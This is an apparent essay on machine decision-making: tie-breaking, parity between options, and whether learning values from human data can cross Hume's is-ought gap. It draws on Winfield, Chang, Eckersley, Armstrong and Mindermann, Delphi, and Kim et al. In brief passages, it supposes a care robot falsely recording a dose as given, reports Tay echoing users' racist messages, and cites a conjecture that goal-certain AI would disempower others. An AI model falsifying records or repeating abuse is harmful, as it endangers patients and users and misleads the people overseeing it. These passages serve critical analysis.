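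With one robot to save, A succeeded every time. The team then sent two robots towards the hole from equal distances in 33 runs. A saved at least one in 19 runs (about 58%), including both in 3 (9%), and saved neither in the other 14. The paper describes a failed run in which the program favoured neither robot, so A tried to rescue both at once, reached neither in time and went back to its own route. On his blog, Winfield calls a run that saved neither "really great dithering" (*On internal models, part 2*, 2014).

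The successes came from small random variations in where and when the robots started, which sometimes led A to detect danger to one of them first. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two, but decided against it because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

A later simulation shows why they were right to be careful. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, recreated the scenario on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated humans. Human 1 never fell into the hole, but human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal. Whenever both humans then moved towards the hole together, it lay between the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues say the outcome would have been different if the robot had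 picked at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole. A navigation detail had determined who would be rescued, although nobody had judged that human 1 mattered more. Similarly, whoever put "wake the patient" at the top of the night-care robot's list may have determined its choice without judging that option to be better.

Robot A also had no way to stick to a decision, because its program restarted its predictions every half second. Tossing a coin each time might only have sent it back and forth. To save anybody, it had to pick one robot and keep going.

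### Four ways to break a tie

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, make the most direct argument that tie-breaking separates people from machines. They start with programs that classify things, such as photographs of animals. Engineers often train several neural networks for the same task and choose among their answers by vote. An odd number of networks prevents a tie when there are two possible answers, but ties can still happen when there are more. Swanepoel and Corks sort the methods for breaking these ties into four kinds, each with a rough equivalent on the ward.

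| Method | Is the animal a dog or a cat? | Wake the patient or call a nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Say "dog" if dogs were commoner in the training photographs | Call if staff usually called on similar nights |
| Mathematics | Compare how confident the networks are | Compare how reliable the scores are |
| An arbitrary feature | Take the class with the lowest index number | Take the first action on the list |
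| Randomness | Give the tied networks random numbers and take the highest | Draw a random number |

An arbitrary rule gives the same result every time the same tie comes up, whereas a random one doesn't.

Swanepoel and Corks contrast these methods with the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices. Chang imagines someone who has examined every reason for becoming a trapeze artist or a philosopher and still can't decide. Tossing a coin would be a poor way to choose a career. Chang thinks the person can instead *make* some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, the reason for choosing the trapeze. She calls this a voluntarist reason, one that gets its force from the person's act of will. Ordinary "given" reasons get their force from the world or from the person's desires.

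In the hiring example, two candidates with similar backgrounds are both a perfect fit for a job. A human manager goes over the details again, finds nothing to separate the candidates, and decides to make one candidate's membership of a debating club her reason for choosing that person. Swanepoel and Corks say that she exercises her agency "to the fullest extent" in doing this, even if the reason looks arbitrary to an observer. They rule out arbitrary and random methods for a decision this important. Voting networks that use logic or mathematics come closer to human deliberation, but they still can't create a reason by willing it. Swanepoel and Corks conclude that current AI lacks a hallmark of agency.

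The animal photographs are a poor test for a will, however, because the animal in each one is either a dog or a cat. A tied vote means only that the networks' outputs don't show which. Settling the question takes more evidence, and it would be absurd for a person to settle it by an act of will.

Hiring is a better case because there may be no right answer, but the manager's conduct is less impressive than the paper suggests. If debating experience makes someone better at the job, she should have counted it already. If it doesn't, the rejected candidate has good reason to complain, and a lottery would at least have given both candidates an equal chance. Swanepoel and Corks can rightly reply that a decision may show agency without being fair, but then we need another way to tell whether the manager created a reason or picked a candidate and found an excuse afterwards.

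### Equal or on a par

Swanepoel and Corks describe a tie as a choice in which the reasons for both options are equal. Chang's hard choices, as *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) describes them, are instead between options on a par, which are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

Slightly improving one of two options can test whether they are equal. Suppose you taste an apple pie and a lemon sorbet and find neither tastier than the other. You like the pie better with whipped cream. If the pie and the sorbet were equally tasty, the pie with cream would be tastier than the sorbet. But you may well find that it isn't. In that case, the original pie and the sorbet weren't equally tasty, even though neither was tastier.

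Any improvement to one of two tied options, even a millionth of a point, settles the night-care robot's choice. If the rest score for calling a nurse rises from 6 to 6.1, perhaps because the nurse on duty has a quieter voice, the total for calling rises from 6.40 to 6.43, and the robot calls the nurse every time. A daughter deciding whether to have her father woken or examined by a nurse might learn about the quieter voice and be as undecided as before. The robot's two options had equal scores, and simply picking one is perfectly sensible in such a case, so how it breaks ties doesn't show how it would handle a hard choice.

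The dessert example doesn't prove that parity exists, because the difficulty of the choice has other possible explanations. One is that you don't really know how much you like each dessert. Chang answers that people have authority over how things taste to them, so ignorance can't explain every case. A second is that the two flavours have no common unit, but neither do falling in love and watching television, and few people would struggle to choose between those. A third is that the desserts can't be compared at all. Chang objects that people facing a hard choice sometimes rationally conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options. This answer is less convincing, because someone who thinks the options are incomparable will say that such people have picked arbitrarily. A fourth explanation, suspected by the philosopher John Broome and others, is that "tastier" is vague.

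Champagne's treatment of Buridan's ass assumes that parity can't arise. The philosopher Mark Balaguer distinguishes a choice between two identical cans from a "torn" decision between different things, such as a can of soup and a banana. Champagne finds the distinction unnecessary because you can adjust the options until the person wants them equally. But if parity exists, some options can't be made equal in this way.

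### Whether numbers can represent parity

Goodman argues that no utility function can represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher. The pie with cream is better than the plain pie, so it must get a higher number. The sorbet is neither better than, worse than nor equal to the plain pie, so its number can't be higher than, lower than or the same as the plain pie's, which rules out every number.

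That conclusion follows if parity is real. Goodman extends it to AI in general, arguing that AI cannot resolve hard choices because machine learning depends on an objective function, which scores a system's results with a single number. But in many systems, the objective function scores the model's performance, not the options it is considering. Engineers could train a model to predict what people say about the pie and the sorbet, and give it a higher score for correctly predicting that they find neither one better. The model would have a single objective without ranking the two desserts on a single scale. Goodman's argument applies most directly to systems like the night-care robot, which give each option a number and choose the option with the highest.

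Even that robot needs only a modest change. Suppose the designer isn't sure how to divide half of the total weight between rest and staff time, so she lets the weight on rest be anything from 0.25 to 0.35. The robot counts one action as better than another only if the first has a higher total at every weight in that range.

| Action | Rest 0.25, staff time 0.25 | Rest 0.35, staff time 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
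| Wake the patient | 6.75 | 6.05 |
| Wait until morning | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Call a nurse | 6.25 | 6.55 |
| Call a nurse with a quieter voice | 6.275 | 6.585 |

Waiting ranks below the other actions at every weight. Waking ranks above calling the ordinary nurse at one end of the range and below it at the other, so neither is better, and they aren't equal. Calling the nurse with the quieter voice ranks above calling the ordinary nurse at every weight, but it doesn't rank above waking at every weight. This is the same pattern as in the example of the pie, the cream and the sorbet, and a program can produce it with a few extra multiplications.

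Chang might say that the new robot represents a gap in its designer's instructions, not the positive relation she calls parity. Still, the robot no longer treats every close case as a tie, which answers Goodman's complaint about the numbers but not his further claim that only people can commit themselves when the numbers don't settle a choice.

Goodman's own example of such a commitment is an algorithm that recommends job candidates. Its designers must first decide what fairness means, and researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions. Some would give men and women the same chance of a recommendation, while others would ensure that a given score means the same thing for both. Designers generally can't satisfy all the definitions at once. Goodman says that some definitions are on a par, so people have to commit to one, and that handing this decision to AI would be "unconscionable".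 But the conflict between the definitions doesn't establish parity, because two definitions can be incompatible even if one is clearly better for hiring.

### Leaving the order uncertain

Eckersley reaches a similar design in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, but starts from results in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. Gustaf Arrhenius showed that any complete ranking of populations implies at least one of six conclusions that most people find hard to believe. One is that for any population of very happy people, there is a better one made up of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living.

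Proofs of this type derive a cycle. In the simplest case, one principle requires outcome B to be better than A, another requires C to be better than B, and a third requires A to be better than C. No ranking can satisfy all three. Eckersley thinks a system facing high-stakes decisions should treat such a conflict as a reason for uncertainty, and describes two ways to build that uncertainty into the system.

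The system could escape the cycle by refusing to rank some pairs, but it would have to leave at least two pairs unranked. If it accepts that B is better than A and that C is better than B, it must also accept that C is better than A, which ranks the third pair.

The system could instead give each comparison a probability, such as 70% that A is better than B. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three principles, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be a third or more. For a cycle of k comparisons, at least one must be 1/k or more, so some doubt will remain however much the system learns.

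Both results assume that the designer keeps all of the principles, though many philosophers reject one. Eckersley thinks rejecting one would be irresponsible in a deployed system while people disagree so much about which one to reject. He also conjectures that powerful agents who are certain of their goals will try to disempower others, and that uncertain ones will be more tolerant.

When no action is clearly best, Eckersley suggests that a system could do nothing, pick at random, look harder for a clearly better action or ask a human, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Under one of his rules, the system takes the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. If every weight in the night-care robot's range is equally likely, calling has a 50% chance of beating waking. The quieter voice raises this to about 53%. With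 a margin of 20 percentage points, the robot would ask for help in both cases. But asking for help on a ward at night takes someone away from other work, which the staff-time module was meant to take into account.

Eckersley's probabilities make most sense if there is a correct ranking that the system doesn't know, though he says they are also compatible with a ranking that can't be known. Chang, by contrast, thinks a choice can be hard even when you know everything relevant to it. Eckersley's unranked pairs are closer to what Chang calls parity, because he means them for cases in which a person is torn between aims that can't be traded off.

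### A robot that commits itself

A designer could also let the original robot do something like what Chang describes. Suppose it breaks the tie by calling the nurse and then moves 0.02 of weight from staff time to rest, making the weights 0.5, 0.32 and 0.18. The next time the same scores come up, waking totals 6.26 and calling 6.46, so the robot calls the nurse without using its tie-breaking rule.

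The robot keeps this new preference even when the alternative improves slightly. If the rest score for waking rises from 2 to 2.1, waking's total reaches only 6.29, whereas under the old weights the same improvement would have made waking win. In this respect the robot behaves a little like someone who has chosen a career as a trapeze artist over one in philosophy and is no longer tempted by a slightly better philosophy job.

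This is arguably a willed reason. The scores did not decide between the options, and the robot gave extra weight to a feature of one of them, the patient's rest. Nobody instructed it to favour rest over staff time. The change also affects what it does on later nights. Chang says that people create their own "rational identity" by willing reasons, and this robot now differs from others of its model because of a choice it made. Ullmann-Margalit used the word "opting" for decisions likely to change a person's beliefs and values so much that they become someone different. Moving 0.02 of weight is a very small change by that standard, but she accepted that every choice changes us somewhat.

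The case against a will starts from the fact that the robot acted because of a list or a random draw, and only afterwards adjusted its weights to fit. If the draw had gone the other way, it would have moved 0.02 from rest to staff time. Waking would then total 6.54 and calling 6.34, and the robot would be just as firmly committed to waking patients. So it did not come to favour rest because of anything about rest itself. A person who did this would be rationalising, like the manager who picks a candidate and then decides that debating is important.

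If the designer reversed the order, so that the robot changed its weights first and then acted on them, another rule or random draw would still have to determine which weight goes up.

A defender can ask the same question about people, such as why the career-chooser put her will behind sequins rather than a quiet life of research. If she did so because she loved sequins, that love was a desire, and by Chang's definition desires supply given reasons. If nothing explains it, her act of will looks a lot like a random draw. Chang could answer that the love of sequins had already counted in full as a given reason, and that willing made it count for more. This reply is coherent, but it describes something very close to raising a weight.

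Still, Chang's account requires the person to take the consideration as counting in favour of what she does, and nothing in the robot corresponds to that. It makes the same adjustment after every tie, whether or not the feature it strengthens is worth strengthening. Chang also thinks people sometimes *drift*, which means intentionally choosing an option without putting themselves behind it, as when someone takes a job for now to see how it goes. The robot can't drift, because it commits itself every time. So this robot imitates a willed reason, as its lack of any attitude to its own weights shows. That lack was already clear from the comparison with Frankfurt's wantons, and the tie adds little to the evidence. A machine that could drift on some nights, commit itself on others and later reconsider would be harder to dismiss.

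### Breaking ties at random

Random tie-breaking may look more promising to libertarians about free will than always taking the first action on the list. If the robot drew a truly random number, earlier causes would no longer fix its choice.

But choosing at random exposes the robot to the luck objection. Nothing in its scores, weights or history would explain why it woke the patient instead of calling the nurse, because a random number decided between them. The robot has less control over the outcome than it had with a fixed rule, since its program no longer determines what it does.

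The philosopher Robert Kane's well-known libertarian reply uses the example of a businesswoman who sees an assault on her way to an important meeting. She wants to stop and help, but she also wants to get to work. In Kane's account, she tries to do both, and the conflict creates noise in her brain that leaves undetermined which effort will succeed. Whichever does, she will have done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. Kane compares her to a man who swings his arm at a glass table to break it. The man is responsible when the glass breaks, even if a chance event in his nerves could have weakened the blow.

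Critics reply that nothing about the businesswoman explains why one effort won. Kane grants that she can't determine the winner in advance, but denies that control requires this. Even if his answer works for her, it does little to show that the robot has a will. The robot's closest counterparts to her two efforts may be the rest module, which favours calling, and the staff-time module, which favours waking. But both modules have finished their work by the time the robot draws a number, so the draw doesn't interfere with anything the robot is trying to do. Adding the noise to the scores themselves would make the design more like Kane's picture, but it still wouldn't give the robot any efforts of will.

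Kabali (2025), in *The Free Will Equation*, proposes building randomness into the whole decision. The machine chooses each action with a probability that depends on its score:

probability of action a ∝ exp((expected reward of a + bonus for novelty) / T)

T is a "temperature". When T is low, the machine nearly always takes the best action, and it spreads its choices more evenly as T rises. The machine raises T after surprising results and otherwise lets it fall. Kabali describes this in terms from quantum physics, with possible actions in "superposition" until one "collapses" into a decision, but he says the physics is an analogy.

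If the robot's totals stand in for expected rewards and there is no bonus, waking and calling are always equally likely. But at a temperature of 1, the robot also waits until morning on about 17% of nights, although waiting scored lower. At a temperature of 0.1, it almost never does. So this kind of randomness breaks ties, but it also sometimes makes the robot take a lower-scoring action.

That can be useful for learning. Kabali tested the idea on a simulated machine with four levers that paid out with different probabilities. After 1,000 steps the best lever changed. An ordinary agent that had almost stopped exploring kept pulling the old one and won about 30–40% of the time, while the "free-will" agent recovered to about 60–70%. But Kabali had told the second agent when the change happened, so the test doesn't show that it could detect the change and decide to explore. He also ran a test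 with ten levers, but in the printed code both agents store what they learn under the number of the current step. That number never recurs, so neither agent could use what it had learned, and the test doesn't show how well either adapts to change.

Kabali concedes that his agent would do the same thing again given the same internal state and the same seed, the number that starts its random-number generator. He says its freedom is about unpredictability and adaptability, "not metaphysical freedom". This repeatability alone could lead a libertarian about free will to deny that the agent is free. Replacing the generator with a device that measured a real quantum event would answer this objection, but the luck objection would then apply again.

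## Whether a system that learns values from facts can reach an ought

The night-care robot could settle close calls by watching the nurses and learning from what they do, instead of using a list or a random draw. Researchers call it value learning when a system infers what to pursue from data such as human choices. The designer would not have to invent the weights. But the data are facts about what people did, and Hume held that nobody can deduce an ought from facts alone.

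### What the gap rules out

Philosophers usually state Hume's point as the claim that no set of purely factual premises entails a moral conclusion. Premises entail a conclusion if it could not be false while they were all true. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives the example of someone who argues that he ought to do something because God commands it. The argument is valid only if he adds the bridge premise that he ought to do what God commands.

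Stated so simply, though, the claim is false. The logician A. N. Prior, who had defended it in a 1949 book, gave counterexamples in a 1960 paper. In one, the premise is that tea-drinking is common in England, and the conclusion is that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. The argument is valid because if a statement is true, then "either that statement or another" is also true, whatever the other statement is. By the same logic, if the dose is due at two, then either the dose is due at two or the robot ought to wake the patient.

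Suppose we class this either-or statement as factual rather than moral, and suppose the dose is not due at two. It follows from these two factual premises that the robot ought to wake the patient, which is a moral conclusion. So the simple claim fails whether we class the either-or statement as moral or as factual.

Pigden repairs the claim by looking at what "ought" contributes to an argument. In Prior's example, you can replace "ought to be shot" with any other phrase of the same grammatical type, such as "are hedgehogs", and the argument remains valid. Pigden calls an expression *vacuous* in an argument if you can swap it this way. He claims instead that a term can't occur non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument unless it also occurs in the premises.

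To prove this, suppose that "ought" occurs non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument but nowhere in the premises. Then replacing it with some other term, perhaps "hedgehog", makes the argument invalid, so the premises could be true while the new conclusion is false. Since the premises don't contain "ought", we can reinterpret that word to mean "hedgehog" without changing what they mean. Under this interpretation the premises could be true while the original conclusion is false, which contradicts the assumption that the original argument was valid.

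This works if "ought" behaves like an ordinary predicate. Many systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, instead treat it as an operator on whole sentences. Some statements containing "ought" then become laws of logic, which follow from any premises. In one early system, it is a law that either an act or its omission is permissible. Pigden answers that these laws are actually moral doctrines, since some moralities recognise tragic situations in which every option is wrong. *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* instead offers two new interpretations of the claim and proves each. An online discussion of Gillian Russell's work compares the gap with other barriers to deduction, such as the one between statements about particular swans and a statement about all swans.

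The repaired claim is secure but modest. It applies to hedgehogs as much as to duties, so it doesn't show that duties are mysterious. Pigden points out in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* that Bentham took Hume's remark for a profound truth, while Thomas Reid thought it true but not profound.

The gap also doesn't show that moral truths are independent of ordinary facts. *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* presents an argument that if naturalism is correct, every moral truth has a purely natural fact that makes it true, and that fact could not hold without the moral truth holding too. Pigden can accept this because his claim is only about logic. Water is H₂O, but you can't deduce that a glass contains H₂O from the premise that it contains water unless you add the premise that water is H₂O. Similarly, if goodness turned out to be some natural property, a robot would still need the premise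 that goodness is that property to deduce moral conclusions from natural facts.

### Searle's promise

John Searle thought that an ordinary human practice gets across the gap. His argument in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) runs as follows:

1. Jones says to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars."
2. So Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. So Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay.
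4. So Jones is under an obligation to pay.
5. So Jones ought to pay.

Between these lines, Searle adds that the circumstances are normal, that saying such words in those circumstances is making a promise, that anyone who promises undertakes an obligation, and that other things are equal. He regards these additions as facts or explanations of what words mean, so in his view he has added no moral premise.

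Critics disagree about which step of Searle's derivation fails. *How not to derive 'ought' from 'is'* objects to the moves to the fourth and fifth lines. Martin, in *What Follows from 'I Promise …'?*, thinks Searle had shown that the main lines of attack were defective, and offers his own diagnosis of a later version. That version uses the notion of a *prima facie* obligation, one that stronger considerations can outweigh. A nurse who promised not to wake a patient overnight would have such an obligation, but might still be right to wake her if her heart rhythm changed.

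The best-known reply to Searle's argument distinguishes reporting the rules of promising from endorsing them. An anthropologist can report that in a certain society a man whose enemy slaps him with a glove is obliged to fight a duel, without thinking that he really ought to fight. We can read Searle's argument in the same way, as a report of what the rules of promising require. Every line is then factual, including the last, which means that Jones ought to pay according to those rules. But if the last line means that Jones really ought to pay, the argument needs the further premise that people ought to follow the rules of promising.

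Searle can answer that anyone who seriously calls something a promise already accepts those rules. That is plausible, since it would be odd to say "I promise, but I don't see why that gives me any reason to do it". If he is right, though, the second line already contains an ought in the word "promised", and the later lines only make it explicit.

Hospitals have many practices of this kind, and a robot could easily learn their rules. If the duty roster assigns the two o'clock dose to the robot, then by the rules of the roster it ought to give the dose. A doctor who had just discovered that the patient was allergic to the drug would see at once that the robot ought not to give it, even though the roster still required it.

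### Oughts that depend on a goal

Much practical advice uses "ought" in a way that a program can handle. For example, if you want the medicine to work by morning, you ought to give it by two. This means roughly that giving the dose by two is the best way to have the medicine working by morning, which is a factual claim, so a program with a sound model of the drug can work it out. Philosophers call this kind of ought conditional or hypothetical. The same model could be used to calculate how much a poisoner "ought" to use, and the answer would be correct in the same sense, but it doesn't follow that he ought to poison anyone.

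Conditional reasoning can go a long way. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a woman called Miriam who gets a flu vaccination, not because she enjoys it but because she wants to avoid flu. He calculates what an outcome is worth to someone as

value = value for its own sake + the difference it makes to other things they value.

Suppose Miriam would lose 10 units of value if she caught flu, and the vaccine reduces her chance of catching it from 20% to 5%. Her expected loss falls from 2 units to 0.5, so the vaccination is worth 1.5 units to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A machine that recorded only that Miriam chose the injection might infer that she likes injections. If it also represented her reasons, it could predict what else she would do to avoid flu.

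De Font-Reaulx thinks this structure lets a machine infer values that people have never had a chance to show. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. Likewise, a night-care robot might work out that patients don't want their medicines mixed up, even if this had never happened on the ward.

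Such chains of reasons have to stop somewhere. De Font-Reaulx quotes a passage in which Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful. If you ask why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. So when the robot traces the chain to its end, it finds what the man wants for its own sake, which is another fact about him.

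An unconditional ought does not depend on what anybody wants. When people say that a nurse ought not to poison her patients, they don't add "if she wants them to live". The robot can calculate that waking and calling are the best actions given its original weights, which is a conditional ought. But the calculation cannot show that the robot should use those weights.

### A hundred nights on the ward

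Suppose the hospital has records of 100 nights on which a sleeping patient was due for a dose. The nurses woke the patient on 70 nights and called a colleague on 30, and never waited until morning. A common model of human choice assumes that people usually take the option they value more, and make more exceptions when the options are close:

P(wake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the utility of waking the patient minus the utility of calling a colleague. If d is 0, the nurses choose each half the time. To find the value that fits the records, the robot turns the formula round:

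d = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

The number is positive, so the model implies that the nurses prefer waking the patient. The estimate from a hundred nights is fairly uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 1.3. If the proportions stayed the same over 10,000 nights, the interval would narrow to between 0.80 and 0.89. The robot would then have a precise description of what these nurses prefer, but that description would not establish that they were right.

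The robot needs a bridge premise to conclude that it ought to do likewise, and several are consistent with the records. One designer might hold that the robot ought to do whatever the nurses value more. Because 0.85 is greater than 0, the robot would then wake the patient on all 100 nights, which no nurse on this ward would do. Another designer might hold that the robot ought to choose each action as often as the nurses did. It would then wake the patient on about 70 nights, chosen at random. But if the nurses called a colleague because certain patients became confused when woken, the robot would often call a colleague on the wrong nights.

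A third designer might want the robot to do what the nurses would have done if they had known all the facts. Perhaps some of them wrongly believed that the drug was useless after two o'clock. De Font-Reaulx gives a simpler case, in which a shopper called Ben picks up a can of anchovies thinking it's tuna. If a machine's data already show that Ben hates anchovies, it can infer that he made a mistake. De Font-Reaulx also gives a harder case, in which someone smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking won't harm him. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether the machine should help him do what he wants or what he would want if he knew better, and more data about smokers won't answer that question.

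In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) reject, as a way to settle every case, the broad premise that machines ought to reflect the values people are observed to have. They call it unacceptable on its face, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised slavery. Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay learned from the people who talked to it. Microsoft shut it down after some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages and it replied in kind.

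Engineers can keep bad examples out of the data, but they need an ethical standard from outside the data to decide which examples are bad. Kim and colleagues describe a robotic wheelchair that learned to stay on the right by watching considerate pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, they suggest, it might have learned to barge through people and become a "demon wheelchair". An engineer could not decide which group the wheelchair should copy just by watching them.

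### Nurses who want the opposite

The model of the ward assumes that nurses tend to do what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They address inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from behaviour.

The formula for the nurses can show the problem if it includes a number b for how their choices depend on their values:

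P(wake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

With b = 1 and d = 0.85, the nurses wake the patient 70% of the time. With b = −1 and d = −0.85, they would rather call a colleague but tend to do the opposite of what they want. They still wake the patient 70% of the time, because the two minus signs cancel. The nurses might instead have no preference and be following a habit.

| Nurses | Utility of waking minus calling | How they choose | Nights on which they wake the patient |
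|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with some noise | 0.85 | Usually do what they value more | 70 in 100 |
| Anti-rational | −0.85 | Usually do what they value less | 70 in 100 |
| Indifferent | 0 | Follow a habit that ignores value | 70 in 100 |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the general result by treating a person as a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and p is a planner, which turns rewards into behaviour. A pair fits if p(R) is what the person does. One pair that always fits has a planner that seeks reward and a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of both gives a second pair that fits, in which the planner avoids reward and whatever the person does gets a reward of -1. In a third, every reward is zero and the planner produces the person's behaviour whatever the rewards are.

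Watching the nurses for longer doesn't help, because the proof assumes the machine can already predict what a person will do in every situation. Interviewing them wouldn't help either if those predictions include everything they would say. A robot that classified the nurses as anti-rational would call a colleague every night, because it would infer that this was what they really wanted.

A machine can't rule out the absurd pairs by choosing the simplest explanation, even if nobody is really like that. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The absurd pairs are among the simplest by this measure, since each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. Reversing both signs in a sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so the machine can't use simplicity to distinguish the nurses'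 wishes from their exact opposite.

A believable explanation is probably longer, because it has to include the mistakes people make. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to contain many such details. This last part of the argument is informal, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, and all their results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language. Even so, the sign reversal is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify people's preferences.

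People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a fairly small set, combined with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

### Why this is a different problem from Hume's

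Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the person's reward function as the "ought". The comparison is misleading, because what a nurse wants is a fact about her, even if her behaviour doesn't reveal it.

Inferring what the nurses prefer and showing that the robot ought to do it are different problems, because either can be solved without the other. If an infallible witness told the hospital that the nurses really do prefer waking the patient, by 0.85, the first problem would be solved. But a patient could still ask Hume's question, why the robot ought to do what nurses prefer. If instead everybody agreed that the robot ought to do what the nurses prefer, the argument would have its bridge premise, but the robot still could not tell from the records which preference the nurses had.

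Calling something a mistake means judging it by a standard of rationality, so the assumptions a machine needs in order to infer preferences may be partly normative. The readers' discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?* contains a good example. The post describes the idea of learning from human behaviour a utility function good enough for a machine to do better for people than they could do for themselves. Such a machine needs a way to identify people's mistakes.

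One reader suggested starting with how people want their lives to go while they work out their values. The machine would provide those conditions, such as safety and time to think, and learn people's values only from the lives that followed. The post's author replied that this plan assumes people can be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go, and the reader admitted to being almost certainly wrong about that too. Somebody has to decide which of a person's words and actions to trust, and observation alone can't settle that.

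### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put online Delphi, a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues had trained on about 1.7 million moral judgments people had made about everyday situations. Users typed in a description of a situation, and Delphi returned a verdict. Its verdict was favorable for helping a friend, but unfavorable for helping a friend spread fake news. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reported that human raters in the researchers' tests accepted about 92% of Delphi's answers, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a larger model without this training.

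Visitors soon found answers that were hard to defend. The psychologist Joseph Austerweil told the New York Times that Delphi approved of killing one person to save 100 others but then disapproved of killing one to save 101. A system that had learned which verdicts tend to go with which phrases could easily reverse itself like this, but someone who held a principle about numbers would not.

Delphi's makers said they were modelling *descriptive* ethics, meaning the moral judgments people actually make. On that reading, "it's wrong" is a prediction about what certain American crowd workers would say, and the 92% is a good measure of success. Zeerak Talat and colleagues, who audited the program in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), objected to automating moral judgment at all. Part of the trouble was that Delphi's answers looked like advice, and a person who asks whether to leave a sick parent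 and reads "it's wrong" will probably take it that way. The website later carried warnings against using the answers as advice.

Better judges might not have helped. Kim and colleagues discuss an earlier system by Susan and Michael Anderson, which learned from the judgments of professional ethicists. The Andersons followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought that the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, as perceptions are the data of science. Kim and colleagues reply that we can't check whether experts' convictions tend to be correct without some other way to find out what is correct. Experts also disagree, and irrelevant details sway them much as they sway everyone else.

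The comparison with science is stronger than they allow. Observations don't entail scientific theories either, and scientists also can't check their senses without using them. So moral judgments could still be evidence for an ought even though no set of them entails one. But treating them as evidence requires assuming that the people who made them are at least somewhat reliable about right and wrong. For Delphi, those people are the crowd workers, and its accuracy score doesn't support the assumption that they are reliable.

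Delphi also shows how a machine can arrive at an ought without deducing one. Its training data were full of words like "wrong" and "should", and it learned to produce them, as children do before they can justify what they say. Hume's point is about what justifies a conclusion, so it doesn't limit what a machine may assert, or perhaps even believe, after enough training.

### Principles joined to data

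If the principles can't come from the data, engineers could put them in separately. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose dividing the work between ethical principles and data. The machine starts with an action plan of the form "if the facts are such-and-such, do A". The principles determine which conditions, called test propositions, must be true for the plan to be permissible. The machine then uses data to check whether the test propositions are true, and the plan is ethical only if they are.

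They use three principles, which concern maximising utility, respecting people's autonomy, and generalisation. Generalisation comes from the Kantian tradition, and in its usual form it requires that you could still act on your reasons if everybody with the same reasons did the same. The night-care robot, for example, might plan to record the dose as given without giving it if the ward is busy and nobody will check. The plan works only as long as staff trust the records. The test proposition is roughly that staff would still trust them if everyone in that position falsified them. A survey or an old scandal could supply evidence that they would not, and the plan would then fail the test.

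In this scheme, the system does not derive any norms from what it observes. Records showing that a patient was woken on 70 of 100 nights can't make waking right, though they might help to show how well patients get back to sleep. People often object that formal rules can't cope with exceptions. *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), which restates the approach, answers that the principles already allow for judgments that depend on context. On the ward, for example, a plan to wake patients might apply only to those who have not asked the staff to let them sleep.

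The scheme is fully consistent with Hume's point, since every ought it produces can be traced to one that someone put in. For the same reason, it can't justify the principles to anyone who doubts them. Kim and colleagues explain briefly why they find theirs reasonable but say they won't defend them in detail, and other engineers could choose different ones. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research in this field, points out that choosing an ethical theory for a system already involves deciding which values the machine should support.

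### Reward as evidence

John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment theory, think that people routinely cross the is-ought gap. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), they observe that we are often unsure what we value and find out by experience. They explain this by arguing that the brain treats its reward signals as evidence about its values, much as it treats signals from the eyes as evidence about objects.

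If reward is evidence of what people value, rather than the thing they value, it can mislead them. Someone who knows that a drug produces pleasure directly may discount the pleasure, just as she discounts an optical illusion. That would explain why many people would refuse a wire in the brain that made them feel wonderful forever. A robot designed this way would use rewards to improve its estimate of what it valued, rather than try to collect as much reward as possible, and would ignore a signal it had identified as coming from a faulty sensor.

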